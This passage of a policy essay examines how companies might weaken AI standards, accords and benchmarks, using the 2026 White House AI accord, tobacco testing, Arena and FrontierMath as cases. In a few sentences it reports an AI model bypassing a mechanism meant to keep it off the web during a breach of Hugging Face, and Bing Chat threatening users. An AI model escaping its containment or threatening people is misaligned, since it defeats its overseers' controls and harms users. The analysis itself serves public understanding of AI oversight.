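Letting companies choose which chapters to sign also gives them less reason to weaken a chapter for everyone else during drafting. They could, for example, skip the copyright chapter, which the lobby group BusinessEurope called "make or break". The drawback is that the strictest chapter may get the fewest signatures.

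### An accord drafted by one of its signatories

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The idea for the pledge came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) broke the story. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before a White House lunch and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and government officials also helped shape the text. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos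 attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

The document has fewer than 400 words. The signatories agreed to put "robust internal controls" on dangerous abilities, such as those useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to have a dedicated team manage them, but they did not define "robust". They also agreed to hire an external auditor, have a committee of each company's board review the results, and meet regularly to develop common standards. Companies were also to make sure their AI did not hack other systems "in unintended ways", which lets each company decide what counts as unintended.

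The Accord set no penalties or dates, though Trump called it "morally binding". AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) found no mechanism for holding a company liable if it broke its commitments. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

The companies were already doing some of what they promised. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that leading laboratories had controls against cyberattacks before the Accord, but these did not always work. In August, OpenAI had disclosed that a model involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. OpenAI already had controls, so a promise to have them would not have prevented this.

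There is no sign that anyone softened a stricter draft of the Accord, so its weakness doesn't look like dilution. A company that writes the first draft can make it unambitious without having to weaken anyone else's proposal. Zuckerberg may have hoped to head off regulation. A week earlier, more than 20 countries had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. But the United States was not among them, and Trump promised on the day of the signing not to support restrictions on AI, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The Accord may therefore have displaced little that the federal government was about to do.

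Meta refused to sign a detailed code that independent experts had written to support a binding law. Fourteen months later, its chief executive drafted a one-page pledge not tied to any law. These actions are consistent with an attempt to replace strict rules with mild ones, but also with a sincere belief that companies should regulate themselves.

### Can a weak text be a useful start?

Zuckerberg defended the Accord as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Underdal's law predicts that a text the whole industry can agree to will be weak. In Zuckerberg's view, organisers should get everyone to agree to something first and make it stricter later. The Accord leaves room for this by saying that it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

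The first few months give the argument some support. In October, a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter, starting a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle AI. Its first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In early December, though, it agreed on dates with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

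| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

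Nine weeks after the signing, some promises that originally had no timetable had dates that outsiders could check. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have missed a deadline, whereas most of the 2023 commitments could not be checked this way. But the dates are still voluntary, and they mostly concern the start of the work. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on 31 December and meet the hiring deadline even if the auditor never reported.

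The record since 2023 is less encouraging. The White House tightened the scope of its commitments within two months but never added a way to monitor them. President Biden also issued an executive order with binding requirements. The government later rescinded the order, while the companies' voluntary commitments stayed in place without becoming stricter. However, Wang and colleagues found that the White House's 2024 commitments on sexual abuse images followed some of their recommendations for better design.

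Courts can also give a weak text force. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that American judges could treat a company's failure to follow the EU Code as a lack of reasonable care if its AI caused harm. Speaking to AFP about the Accord, the French lawyer Eric Barbry similarly said that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" when demands for regulation are growing. But if a court took the Accord as the measure of reasonable care, a company that had hired an auditor and held a board meeting could claim to have done enough.

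## Can members influence the shared tests by which their AI systems are judged?

Companies that pledge to test their AI systems have an interest in how the tests work, because an easy test makes the pledge easier to keep. The best-documented precedent is the machine test for tar and nicotine in cigarettes. Legal settlements in the United States made the tobacco companies' internal files public, so outsiders can read what the companies wanted from the committee that set the test.

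### The ISO cigarette test

A smoking machine takes puffs of a set volume and length, and a laboratory measures the tar and nicotine in the smoke. The US Federal Trade Commission specified the first such test in 1966. CORESTA, a research association dominated by tobacco companies, published a similar one in 1969, and ISO based its standard on CORESTA's methods.

Manufacturers can lower the machine's reading by putting tiny holes around the filter, which let in air and dilute the smoke. Smokers generally don't inhale less as a result. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* explains that they adjust how they smoke, consciously or not, to get the nicotine they want. Their lips can also block the holes, which the machine leaves open. British American Tobacco marketed its Barclay brand as having 1 mg of tar, but the figure was 5 mg when the filter's air channels were blocked.

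Barclay was an extreme case, but the test understates what smokers inhale from other cigarettes too. *Characteristic Human Individual Puffing Profiles Can Generate More TNCO* used a machine to copy real smokers' puffing patterns and concluded that people probably take in at least twice as much tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide as the ISO test shows. A Rotterdam court has also confirmed that the ISO method gives readings that are too low, according to *Protecting public health and the environment*.

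The companies' files show how they controlled the standard. In 1993, a Philip Morris employee wrote that the industry controlled CORESTA completely and made up about 80 per cent of ISO's tobacco committee. The employee advised doing all the technical work in CORESTA and then having ISO endorse it. At the ISO committee's 1995 meeting, apart from two people who ran the secretariat, only seven of the 52 present said they represented a national standards body. The chair had worked for Imperial Tobacco and is credited with inventing a type of ventilated filter.

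CORESTA also tried to keep outsiders out of the important decisions. Minutes from 1996 record that government laboratories were "eager to have their say" at ISO. For a planned test of hand-rolled cigarettes, CORESTA proposed choosing the methods first and only then inviting such laboratories to help validate them.

Control of the test helped cigarette companies comply with the law. A European directive of 1990 limited cigarettes to 15 mg of tar. Philip Morris had expected the limit since 1988 and, according to a 1993 memo by one of its executives, responded by leading a three-year effort to harmonise the testing methods of 23 markets. Marlboro cigarettes sold in Europe tested at about 15.5 mg under the old method and about 14.5 mg under the new one, although "no product change ever took place". The executive described the work as a strategy for dealing with the limit, though a common method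 also had a legitimate use, because results from different national methods varied by about 10 per cent.

Competition between companies exposed one flaw in the test but did not fix the general problem. Philip Morris complained that the machine misread Barclay, and the two companies fought over it at ISO meetings from 1985 to 1988. In 1989 they agreed that CORESTA would develop a new method for filters like Barclay's that left the results for conventional ventilated filters unchanged. Smokers also blocked the holes in conventional filters, but both companies sold cigarettes with those filters.

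The tobacco companies wanted the committee to succeed in producing a test that they controlled, so the case is closer to regulatory capture than to spoiler participation. Their defenders can add that the machine was meant only to rank cigarettes, as the Federal Trade Commission said in 1967, and not to measure what a person inhales. But the companies used its readings to sell cigarettes as "light" and "mild", which led many smokers to believe these were safer.

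### Who decides what a test covers?

A company can influence an AI test through what the test covers, who may examine the model, which results become public and who pays. Coverage matters because a test of whether a model can help build chemical weapons won't reveal that Halden's hiring software rejects older applicants.

In the United States, companies can take part in this choice through a consortium run by NIST, the agency that published Dual EC. The consortium began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and brought together more than 280 organisations. Its members include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the name, gave the group a wider mission that includes promoting the use of American AI, and invited new members.

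The consortium has six task groups. One writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards on testing AI that NIST will submit to private standards bodies. A member that shapes a zero draft can influence a standard before the formal committee meets, much as the people who wrote ISO and IEC texts influenced the European standards that JTC 21 based on them. Other groups work on evaluation methods, templates for documenting AI systems, and chemical and biological security.

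NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* describe rules that would make some spoiler tactics harder. Only organisations can join, and NIST screens them first. Each must sign a research agreement that names everyone who will contribute, even informally. NIST can therefore see when several participants work for the same company, which the European Commission can't do from JTC 21's platform.

Members may describe their role in public only with a statement that NIST has written, which warns that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium. Halden could say that it was a member, but not that it had helped to write a test or that its software had passed one, so membership would help its reputation less. Read literally, the rule would also stop a member from telling the public that others were weakening a test.

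The FAQs do not explain how a task group settles disagreements, which would matter most to a spoiler. The entry rules also do not guarantee a balance between AI developers and their critics, because NIST accepts qualified applicants in the order they apply. If the consortium takes on national security research, NIST alone will decide which members can join the groups doing it, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

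Other bodies give developers a more direct role. The Frontier Model Forum consults the companies that its testing guidance covers. At MLCommons, influence would depend on who chooses a benchmark's tasks and who approves its final version.

Governments can narrow a testing programme too. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Lutnick wanted it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI. This moved the institute away from a broader idea of AI safety, but the government made the decision, so it is not evidence that consortium members influenced the tests.

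The centre also relies on companies to develop tests. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the company's first benchmark from its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### Who may examine the model?

Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model or read its internal records. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by developers or by assessors they choose. The auditors that six companies agreed to hire under the White House Accord are also chosen by the developers.

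The US government's AI centre has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it is a fragile check on those companies. It has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and a White House office recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Government testing does little to inform the public if the findings aren't published.

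An assessor chosen by the developer can sometimes tell the public more. After a group of OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August 2026 (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In October, a dispute arose over why OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, OpenAI's technical contact for METR, said the company had told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, while OpenAI said all three had violated its policies on handling information and did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

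METR's report shows that findings don't always stay private when a company chooses its assessor, but not that the next assessor will get the same access. A developer with that choice can pick a more compliant assessor next time or agree to a narrower investigation.

### Which results reach the public?

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns these votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for estimating skill from contests between pairs. On its scale, a model that is D points ahead of another should win this share of their contests:

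1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time, and a 10-point lead about 51 per cent.

Developers can also test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels. They receive the scores privately, and models they never release don't appear in the public ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 such models from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. Meta's tests came shortly before it released Llama 4. The count is approximate because it relied on the models' own answers to identify their developers.

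Testing many versions and releasing only the best raises a developer's score even if all the versions are equally good. If chance varies each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten equally good versions will on average score about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

To test this in practice, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them in the ranking. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise, because their margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can hide the lower score benefits from the noise.

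The two sides also disagreed on several other points.

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from private testing | About 100 points from ten versions, in a simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive |
| Who can test privately | A few preferred companies | Any developer, if Arena has capacity |
| Open models' share of Arena's contests | 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for those with only open weights | 40.9% for both kinds together |
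| Gain from training on Arena data | Win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rises from 23.5% to 49.9% | ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't apply to Arena |

Arena and its critics are closer on open models than they seem, since the two shares found by Singh and colleagues add up to 38.6 per cent. They disagree much more about private testing. The simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ, and elsewhere in the paper they put the gain from 20 versions at only about 50 points. Arena's estimate is much lower, but Arena runs the ranking in question. Eight of the paper's 13 authors also had an interest, because they worked for Cohere, an AI developer that competes on Arena.

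Arena argued that any large gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is persuasive if Arena's voters want the same things as the model's other users. If they don't, private testing helps a company find the version that Arena's voters like best. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar risk, that models become overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

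Private testing also gives a company more data to train on. When Singh and colleagues increased their entries from one version to three, the share of users' requests they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. Meta's 27 versions could have given it much more data, although its private scores and any use it made of the data are not public.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to let each developer test no more than about three versions at once. Arena, then called LMArena, only partly met these requests in the policy it published in May 2025. If a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, Arena labels the released model's score "provisional" until the model has received 2,000 new votes. Developers can still keep the scores of unreleased models private, but Arena promised to publish all the votes behind its public ranking from July 2025.

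The case is good evidence that large developers used a shared test to their own advantage. They could do this within Arena's rules, which had allowed private testing since March 2024. Singh and colleagues suggest that some of the problems may have built up as the organisers made concessions to large companies.

### Who pays for the test?

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch kept the problems unpublished to prevent AI models from seeing the answers during training. Existing models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25 per cent, as Fortune (2025) reported.

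The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post that drew attention to the arrangement, noted that the first four versions of Epoch's paper had not mentioned the company's support. According to The Decoder, the post also claimed that the more than 60 mathematicians who had helped create the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

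Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore could not study the problems as OpenAI could.

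Epoch and OpenAI share responsibility for the late disclosure. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before o3's launch. However, the contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, and Epoch admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

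There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and it had verbally agreed with Epoch not to. Even without training on them, a developer that can run the problems repeatedly can choose whichever version or settings score best. The 50 problems with secret solutions offer some protection, but only against large effects. A score of 25 per cent on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so a true success rate ten points lower on unfamiliar problems might not be detected.

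OpenAI's money also made a demanding test possible. Most existing models failed nearly all of its problems. Epoch had approached several potential funders before reaching the agreement with OpenAI. The Federation of American Scientists wants an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which could make them less dependent on the developers they assess.

Arena's own business now creates the same conflict. In September 2025, it began selling detailed analyses of models' performance, and its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). By June 2026, sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million, up from $30 million in December (The Next Web, 2026).

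In October, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion and presented itself as a neutral judge of whether AI is safe in everyday use. It also started ranking models on alignment, which covers whether a model does things the user didn't ask for, misattributes facts or falsely reports finishing a task. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that several models from OpenAI, an Arena customer, were near the top of the first list. They may have earned those places, but a company that sells services to the developers it ranks has to persuade outsiders that its customers get no special treatment.

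Developers that pay for a test usually want it to succeed, because a high score does little for them if nobody trusts the ranking. OpenAI sought good results from FrontierMath and Meta sought them from Arena, and neither case shows a company taking part to obstruct the test. A spoiler would be more likely to join an evaluation consortium and then withhold its model or its funding. Outsiders might see only that the consortium had published no results for that company, which could also happen because of cost, a security concern or a dispute over trade secrets.

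## How can a spoiler be told from an honest objector?

An objection in a committee can be as hard to interpret as a developer's refusal to let a consortium test its model. An engineer who calls a fixed error limit unscientific may believe it, or may work for an employer that wants no limit. A capable spoiler also behaves well most of the time. Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* describes inside spoilers as stealthy, complying just enough to convince others of their goodwill.

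The wording of an objection reveals little about motive. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) present three statements together and ask readers to guess who made them. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence" on tobacco. In 1990, Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 2024, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that the risks might justify the precautions in a California AI bill, but that "current evidence suggests otherwise". Although the comparison invites suspicion of the third statement, anyone who sincerely thought the evidence was weak would have to say much the same thing.

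### Five kinds of evidence

The best evidence of intent is an internal document that states it, such as the tobacco companies' memos about controlling the ISO test. Such a document can still mislead, because its author may have acted alone, as Microsoft said of the Swedish memo, or may have exaggerated to impress a manager. These documents are also rare, partly because lawyers advise against writing them. Casper and colleagues quote published legal guidance warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help the other side in court. A company that avoids recording dangers will probably also avoid recording a plan to stall a committee, so a lack of documents is only weak evidence of innocence.

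The next kind of evidence is a company taking contradictory positions in different forums, which outsiders can often find without a court order. Suppose Halden's engineer tells the committee that nobody can reliably measure errors across age groups, while its sales staff tell customers that the software makes errors on fewer than 2 per cent of older applicants. At least one of these statements is wrong or careless, but the two departments may simply not have talked to each other. A company might also promise safety assessments voluntarily and oppose a rule requiring them, because it can revise its own promise but not the rule.

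A third sign is an objection that continues after the committee has addressed it. Halden's engineer says the error limit is unfair to customers with few applicants, the committee exempts them, and she opposes the limit as strongly as before. She may have an honest reason, since an amendment can miss the point of an objection or create a new problem. The committee can learn more by asking her, before it changes anything, what would satisfy her. If she names a change, gets it and still objects without raising a new problem, few innocent explanations remain. If she can't name one, she may be stalling or may think the whole approach is wrong.

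Undisclosed common employers are weaker evidence of spoiling. If several apparently independent experts work for one company, as interviewees alleged about JTC 21, their agreement counts for less, but this doesn't show that they want the standard to fail. They may not have disclosed their employer only because nobody asked. The same question arises outside committees. Casper and colleagues found that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. However, academics often list only their universities, and the other 12 authors made the same argument.

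Membership counts are the weakest evidence of the five, because they show who had the opportunity to spoil but not who wanted to. Companies may fill most of the seats because they have the experts and can pay for the travel. Even a rush of new members may mean little, as with the countries that joined SC 34 and then did not vote.

### What does a repeated late objection prove?

People who see suspicious behaviour often forget to ask how common spoilers are, which is called the base rate. Suppose that 10 per cent of objectors are spoilers, and that 60 per cent of spoilers raise repeated late objections, compared with 20 per cent of honest objectors. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

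Out of 1,000 objectors, 100 are spoilers, and 60 of them raise repeated late objections. Of the 900 honest objectors, 180 do the same. The probability that such an objector is a spoiler is therefore

60 / (60 + 180) = 25 per cent.

Spoilers are three times as likely as honest objectors to show the behaviour, yet three out of four people who show it are honest, because honest objectors are far more numerous. The probability that someone who shows it is a spoiler depends heavily on the base rate. It would be about 6 per cent if only 2 per cent of objectors were spoilers, and about 56 per cent if 30 per cent were.

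Further evidence can quickly change the probability that an objector is a spoiler. Suppose that 40 per cent of spoilers also contradict themselves in another forum, compared with 5 per cent of honest objectors. Of the 240 people with repeated late objections, 24 spoilers and nine honest objectors would then show both signs, and the probability would rise to 73 per cent. This calculation assumes that the two signs are independent within each group, but they may not be, because an honest but disorganised company is likely both to miss deadlines and to contradict itself.

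A chair who publicly accused everyone with repeated late objections would be wrong three times out of four. Excluding them all would remove 180 honest objectors and still leave 40 of the 100 spoilers in place. Excluding them would be worthwhile only if the average spoiler did more than three times as much harm as the average honest objector did good. Honest objectors can do a great deal of good. For example, Kristian Gjøsteen correctly warned about Dual EC, but his warning missed the deadline for comments.

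At 73 per cent, the case for a private inquiry is much stronger, but more than a quarter of the people under suspicion would still be innocent. The committee can usually avoid the question by judging the objection instead of the objector, because it should reject a bad argument or fix a real flaw no matter who raises it.

### Character or opportunity?

The calculation treats spoilers as a fixed kind of member. Stedman's theory does too, up to a point, but it divides them into three types. Limited spoilers want something specific, such as redress for a grievance. Total spoilers want complete power and will not compromise. Greedy spoilers have goals that grow or shrink with the losses and risks they expect. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* argues that peacemakers must identify the type correctly, because a concession can satisfy a limited spoiler but not a total one. A greedy spoiler will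 take the concession and ask for more unless something restrains it.

Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major reversed this reasoning. In a passage quoted in *Identifying Spoiling Behavior and Spoiler Management Strategies*, a student essay published by E-International Relations, they argue that the range of achievable outcomes determines which type of spoiler appears. How far a party goes depends largely on whether it thinks it can change the situation on its own, and on how much risk it will accept. Without any change in its character, Halden might bargain in good faith under a chair who is willing to overrule it, then start stalling under a new chair who treats every objection as a veto, because stalling could now achieve more.

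If Greenhill and Major are right, a member's record in one body is a poor guide to its behaviour in another with different rules, and making obstruction less effective may be more useful than investigating the member's motives. They only partly disagree with Stedman, since his greedy spoilers already respond to what they stand to lose. But opportunity can't explain everything, because every country in the UN climate talks has the same formal power to object and few have used it as persistently as Saudi Arabia.

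Newman and Richmond (2006), in *Challenges to peacebuilding*, argue that calling a group a spoiler may serve a political agenda, and that most parties are capable of spoiling at some stage. At their workshops, some contributors to the book thought spoilers were easy to identify from their opposition to a peace process, while others thought the term mostly reflected the bias of outside powers. GSDRC adds that an imposed or badly designed peace process can encourage spoiling. A committee with several obstructive members might therefore examine its own procedures before examining their motives.

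Newman and Richmond still think that some parties join talks with "devious objectives", such as gaining time or legitimacy, and have no interest in compromise. A company could join a standards committee for the same reasons. But wanting time or legitimacy does not make a party an extremist. *Peace Processes and the Role of Spoilers* (Nascimento, 2018) reviews Andrew Reiter's study of 300 peace agreements in civil wars. Reiter concluded that spoiling is basically a bargaining tool that parties use when other strategies have failed. It seriously threatened agreements only in specific circumstances, and sometimes strengthened peace in the long term. Reiter studied violence, so the findings may not carry over to committees, but they give some reason not to assume that a member who obstructs one draft will oppose every draft.

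### When is a call for more evidence a delaying tactic?

Halden's engineer argued that the science was too unsettled for a fixed error limit. Casper and colleagues describe how industries used similar arguments to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, who had been head of research at British American Tobacco and helped run its campaign of delay, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

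Green knew the tactic from the inside, but "always" goes too far. The danger was real in all the historical examples. To estimate how often a call for evidence is merely tactical, researchers would also need cases in which the people who asked for more evidence turned out to be right. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who wants evidence-based AI policy as a single camp.

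Their distinction between substantive and process rules offers a better test. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their AI systems, for example by banning a use. Process rules cover how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting rule, because the reports would supply the missing evidence. Developers already hold much of that evidence. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023.

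An objector who says that too little is known should therefore support ways of finding out. Halden's engineer instead opposed publishing the test results that might have settled the matter. Her concern about trade secrets may have been genuine, but she could have proposed reporting the results confidentially to a regulator.

The best reply to Casper and colleagues is that serious advocates of evidence-based policy already accept much of this. In their 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. They also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that the article gave regulators no particular role in these. Someone can honestly hold this position, because a bad rule may do lasting damage and be hard to repeal.

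Process rules can be badly designed too. Some would apply only to models that exceed a set cost or amount of computing power, and neither measure reliably indicates danger. Casper and colleagues accept this but think the value of better information far outweighs the burden of some unnecessary paperwork. They answer the objection that reporting leads to stricter regulation by arguing that it would do so only if the information persuaded policymakers.

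In practice, a reporting rule can work much like a limit. If Halden had to publish its error rates, customers might refuse to buy software with a rate above 5 per cent. A company may therefore have a consistent commercial reason to oppose both kinds of rule. Its opposition to reporting is evidence that it wants something besides better science, but not that it wants the standard to fail.

### Members who want stricter rules

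Members can also block a text because they find it too weak, as the EU and several climate-vulnerable countries did at Antalya. Such members can still meet the definition of spoiler participation. A campaign group that blocks a weak draft to get a stronger one is bargaining. But it is a spoiler, however good its reasons, if it joined the committee to prevent any standard, perhaps hoping that lawmakers would then ban hiring software altogether.

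The same evidence applies to such a group. It might write in an internal strategy paper that the committee must fail. It might call a 3 per cent error limit unacceptable in one country while praising a 5 per cent limit in another, though it may honestly see 5 per cent as progress if that country had no limit before. It might get the limit it asked for and then demand a lower one, perhaps because of new research. Several charities that seem independent might share one funder, but that funder may simply support groups that already agree. A committee made up mostly of campaigners is no better evidence of intent than one full of companies.

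Observers tend to forgive obstruction by the side they support. One safeguard is to describe the conduct without naming the member or saying what it was pushing for, and ask whether it still looks like spoiling. For example, "a member rejected the amendment it had requested" should count equally against Halden and its critics.

### How could researchers measure spoiling?

One useful study would follow every comment from the first draft to the final text and record who submitted it, whether it would make the text stricter or weaker, and whether the drafters accepted it. Corporate Europe Observatory did something similar for parts of the EU Code of Practice, but it chose provisions that supported its case. A fuller study would include all the changes or a random sample.

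Suppose the drafters accepted 40 per cent of companies' proposals to weaken the text but 20 per cent of similar proposals from everyone else. The companies might have had more influence, or their proposals might have been better. To separate these explanations, experts could rate each proposal without knowing who wrote it. Acceptance rates would still measure influence, not intent. To learn something about intent, researchers could check whether members later supported the text if the drafters had accepted their comments.

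A second design would compare committees before and after a rule change. For example, some committees might start requiring experts to disclose their employers, and their average project might then shorten from 40 months to 34. If projects in similar committees without the rule shortened from 40 months to 38 over the same period, the rule's estimated effect would be the difference between the two changes, a reduction of four months.

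This comparison can mislead if committees adopt rules in response to a crisis. The IEEE changed the voting rules in its 802.20 group when the conflict was at its worst, and some improvement might have followed anyway. A standards body could avoid the problem by introducing a new rule in a few randomly chosen committees first. It should also keep the same records throughout, because the 802.20 supervisors lost their data on individual votes when they switched to one vote per company.

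Neither design would supply the figures needed for the base-rate calculation. Researchers could look for them in disputes where litigation later made companies' internal files public, as happened with tobacco. One team would score each member's conduct in the committee from the minutes alone, noting late objections, contradictions and demands that continued after the committee had satisfied them. A second team would judge the members' aims from the internal files. Comparing the two sets of judgements would show how often each sign appeared among spoilers and among honest objectors. Companies that end up in court are probably not typical, so the results would be a better guide to how informative each sign is than to how common spoilers are.

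## Which membership and voting rules limit spoilers?

Committees can rarely prove that a member is a spoiler, but they can limit what any member can do. Standards bodies wrote most of their membership and voting rules to keep decisions fair. These rules also make some spoiling tactics slow or expensive, though members can often get around the rules and can use a few of them against honest colleagues.

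### Balance and dominance

In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the private organisations that develop national standards. ANSI (2025) expects them to sort each committee's voting members into interest categories, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. Traditionally, no category should hold more than a third of the seats on a safety standards committee, or a majority on any other committee.

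ANSI's limit on any one category's share of a committee makes it harder for one industry to fill the committee, but the limit isn't strict. An organisation whose committee exceeds it has to look for members from other categories but doesn't have to find any. The organisation can also ask ANSI to approve a different formula.

Halden, the hypothetical seller of hiring software, might try to evade the limit by paying a consultant to sit as a general-interest member. But ANSI's rules normally classify consultants by the interests of whoever employs or sponsors them, and they forbid organisations from inventing categories just to avoid the limit.

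A separate rule bans dominance, which means using "superior leverage, strength, or representation" to deny other views a fair hearing. The organisation has to test for dominance only if someone with a direct interest complains in writing, so the rule depends on such a person noticing the problem and being willing to report it.

ANSI has advised that one group can dominate a balanced committee and that an unbalanced committee may have no dominant group, according to *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021). A balanced committee also offers little protection if a later vote is open to anyone who pays to join, as the steel companies showed in the Allied Tube case.

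Other bodies avoid numerical limits. In 2019, ISO told its national members not to use quotas, because technical fields differ too much for a general rule. The IETF, the internet standards body, has no balance rule for its working groups and argues that letting everyone take part has much the same effect. Baron and colleagues call this approach effective, although one of them, Contreras, has served as the IETF's legal counsel.

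### Earning a vote and keeping it

Requiring newcomers to attend meetings before they can vote makes it impractical to pack a committee at the last minute. Sweden's standards body adopted such a rule after the Office Open XML vote. IEEE 802, the IEEE committee responsible for Ethernet and Wi-Fi, has a stricter one. Its *Policies and Procedures for Standards Development* (2022) requires a newcomer to attend at least 75 per cent of the meeting slots at two of the last four plenary sessions, though an interim session can replace one of them. Voting rights normally begin at the third plenary session the newcomer attends.

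This makes votes expensive. *IEEE 802.3 Working Group Closing Plenary* (Law, 2026) lists the fee for the July 2026 session as $1,100, before a discount for people who stay at the official hotel. At that price, three sessions cost $3,300 per voter, plus travel and working time. The steel companies paid a little over $430 per recruit in 1980, and each recruit had to attend only one meeting.

But the rule has an important gap. Anyone who attends the first session of a new working group can get a vote on request. A company that expects a group to write an unwelcome AI standard can therefore easily fill it with supporters at the start, when members are settling the group's direction.

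Online meetings have weakened the rule too. Kochuparambil (2025), in *Voting Next Steps*, warned IEEE 802's leaders that people could earn attendance credit by clicking into the attendance system four times, whether or not they listened. In theory, even a fake person could gain a vote. Her slides name no case in which this happened. The leaders discussed counting votes only in the room or giving credit only for attending in person, and under their timetable new rules would have taken effect by July 2026. The attendance requirement that Law showed that month still did not distinguish between attending in person and online.

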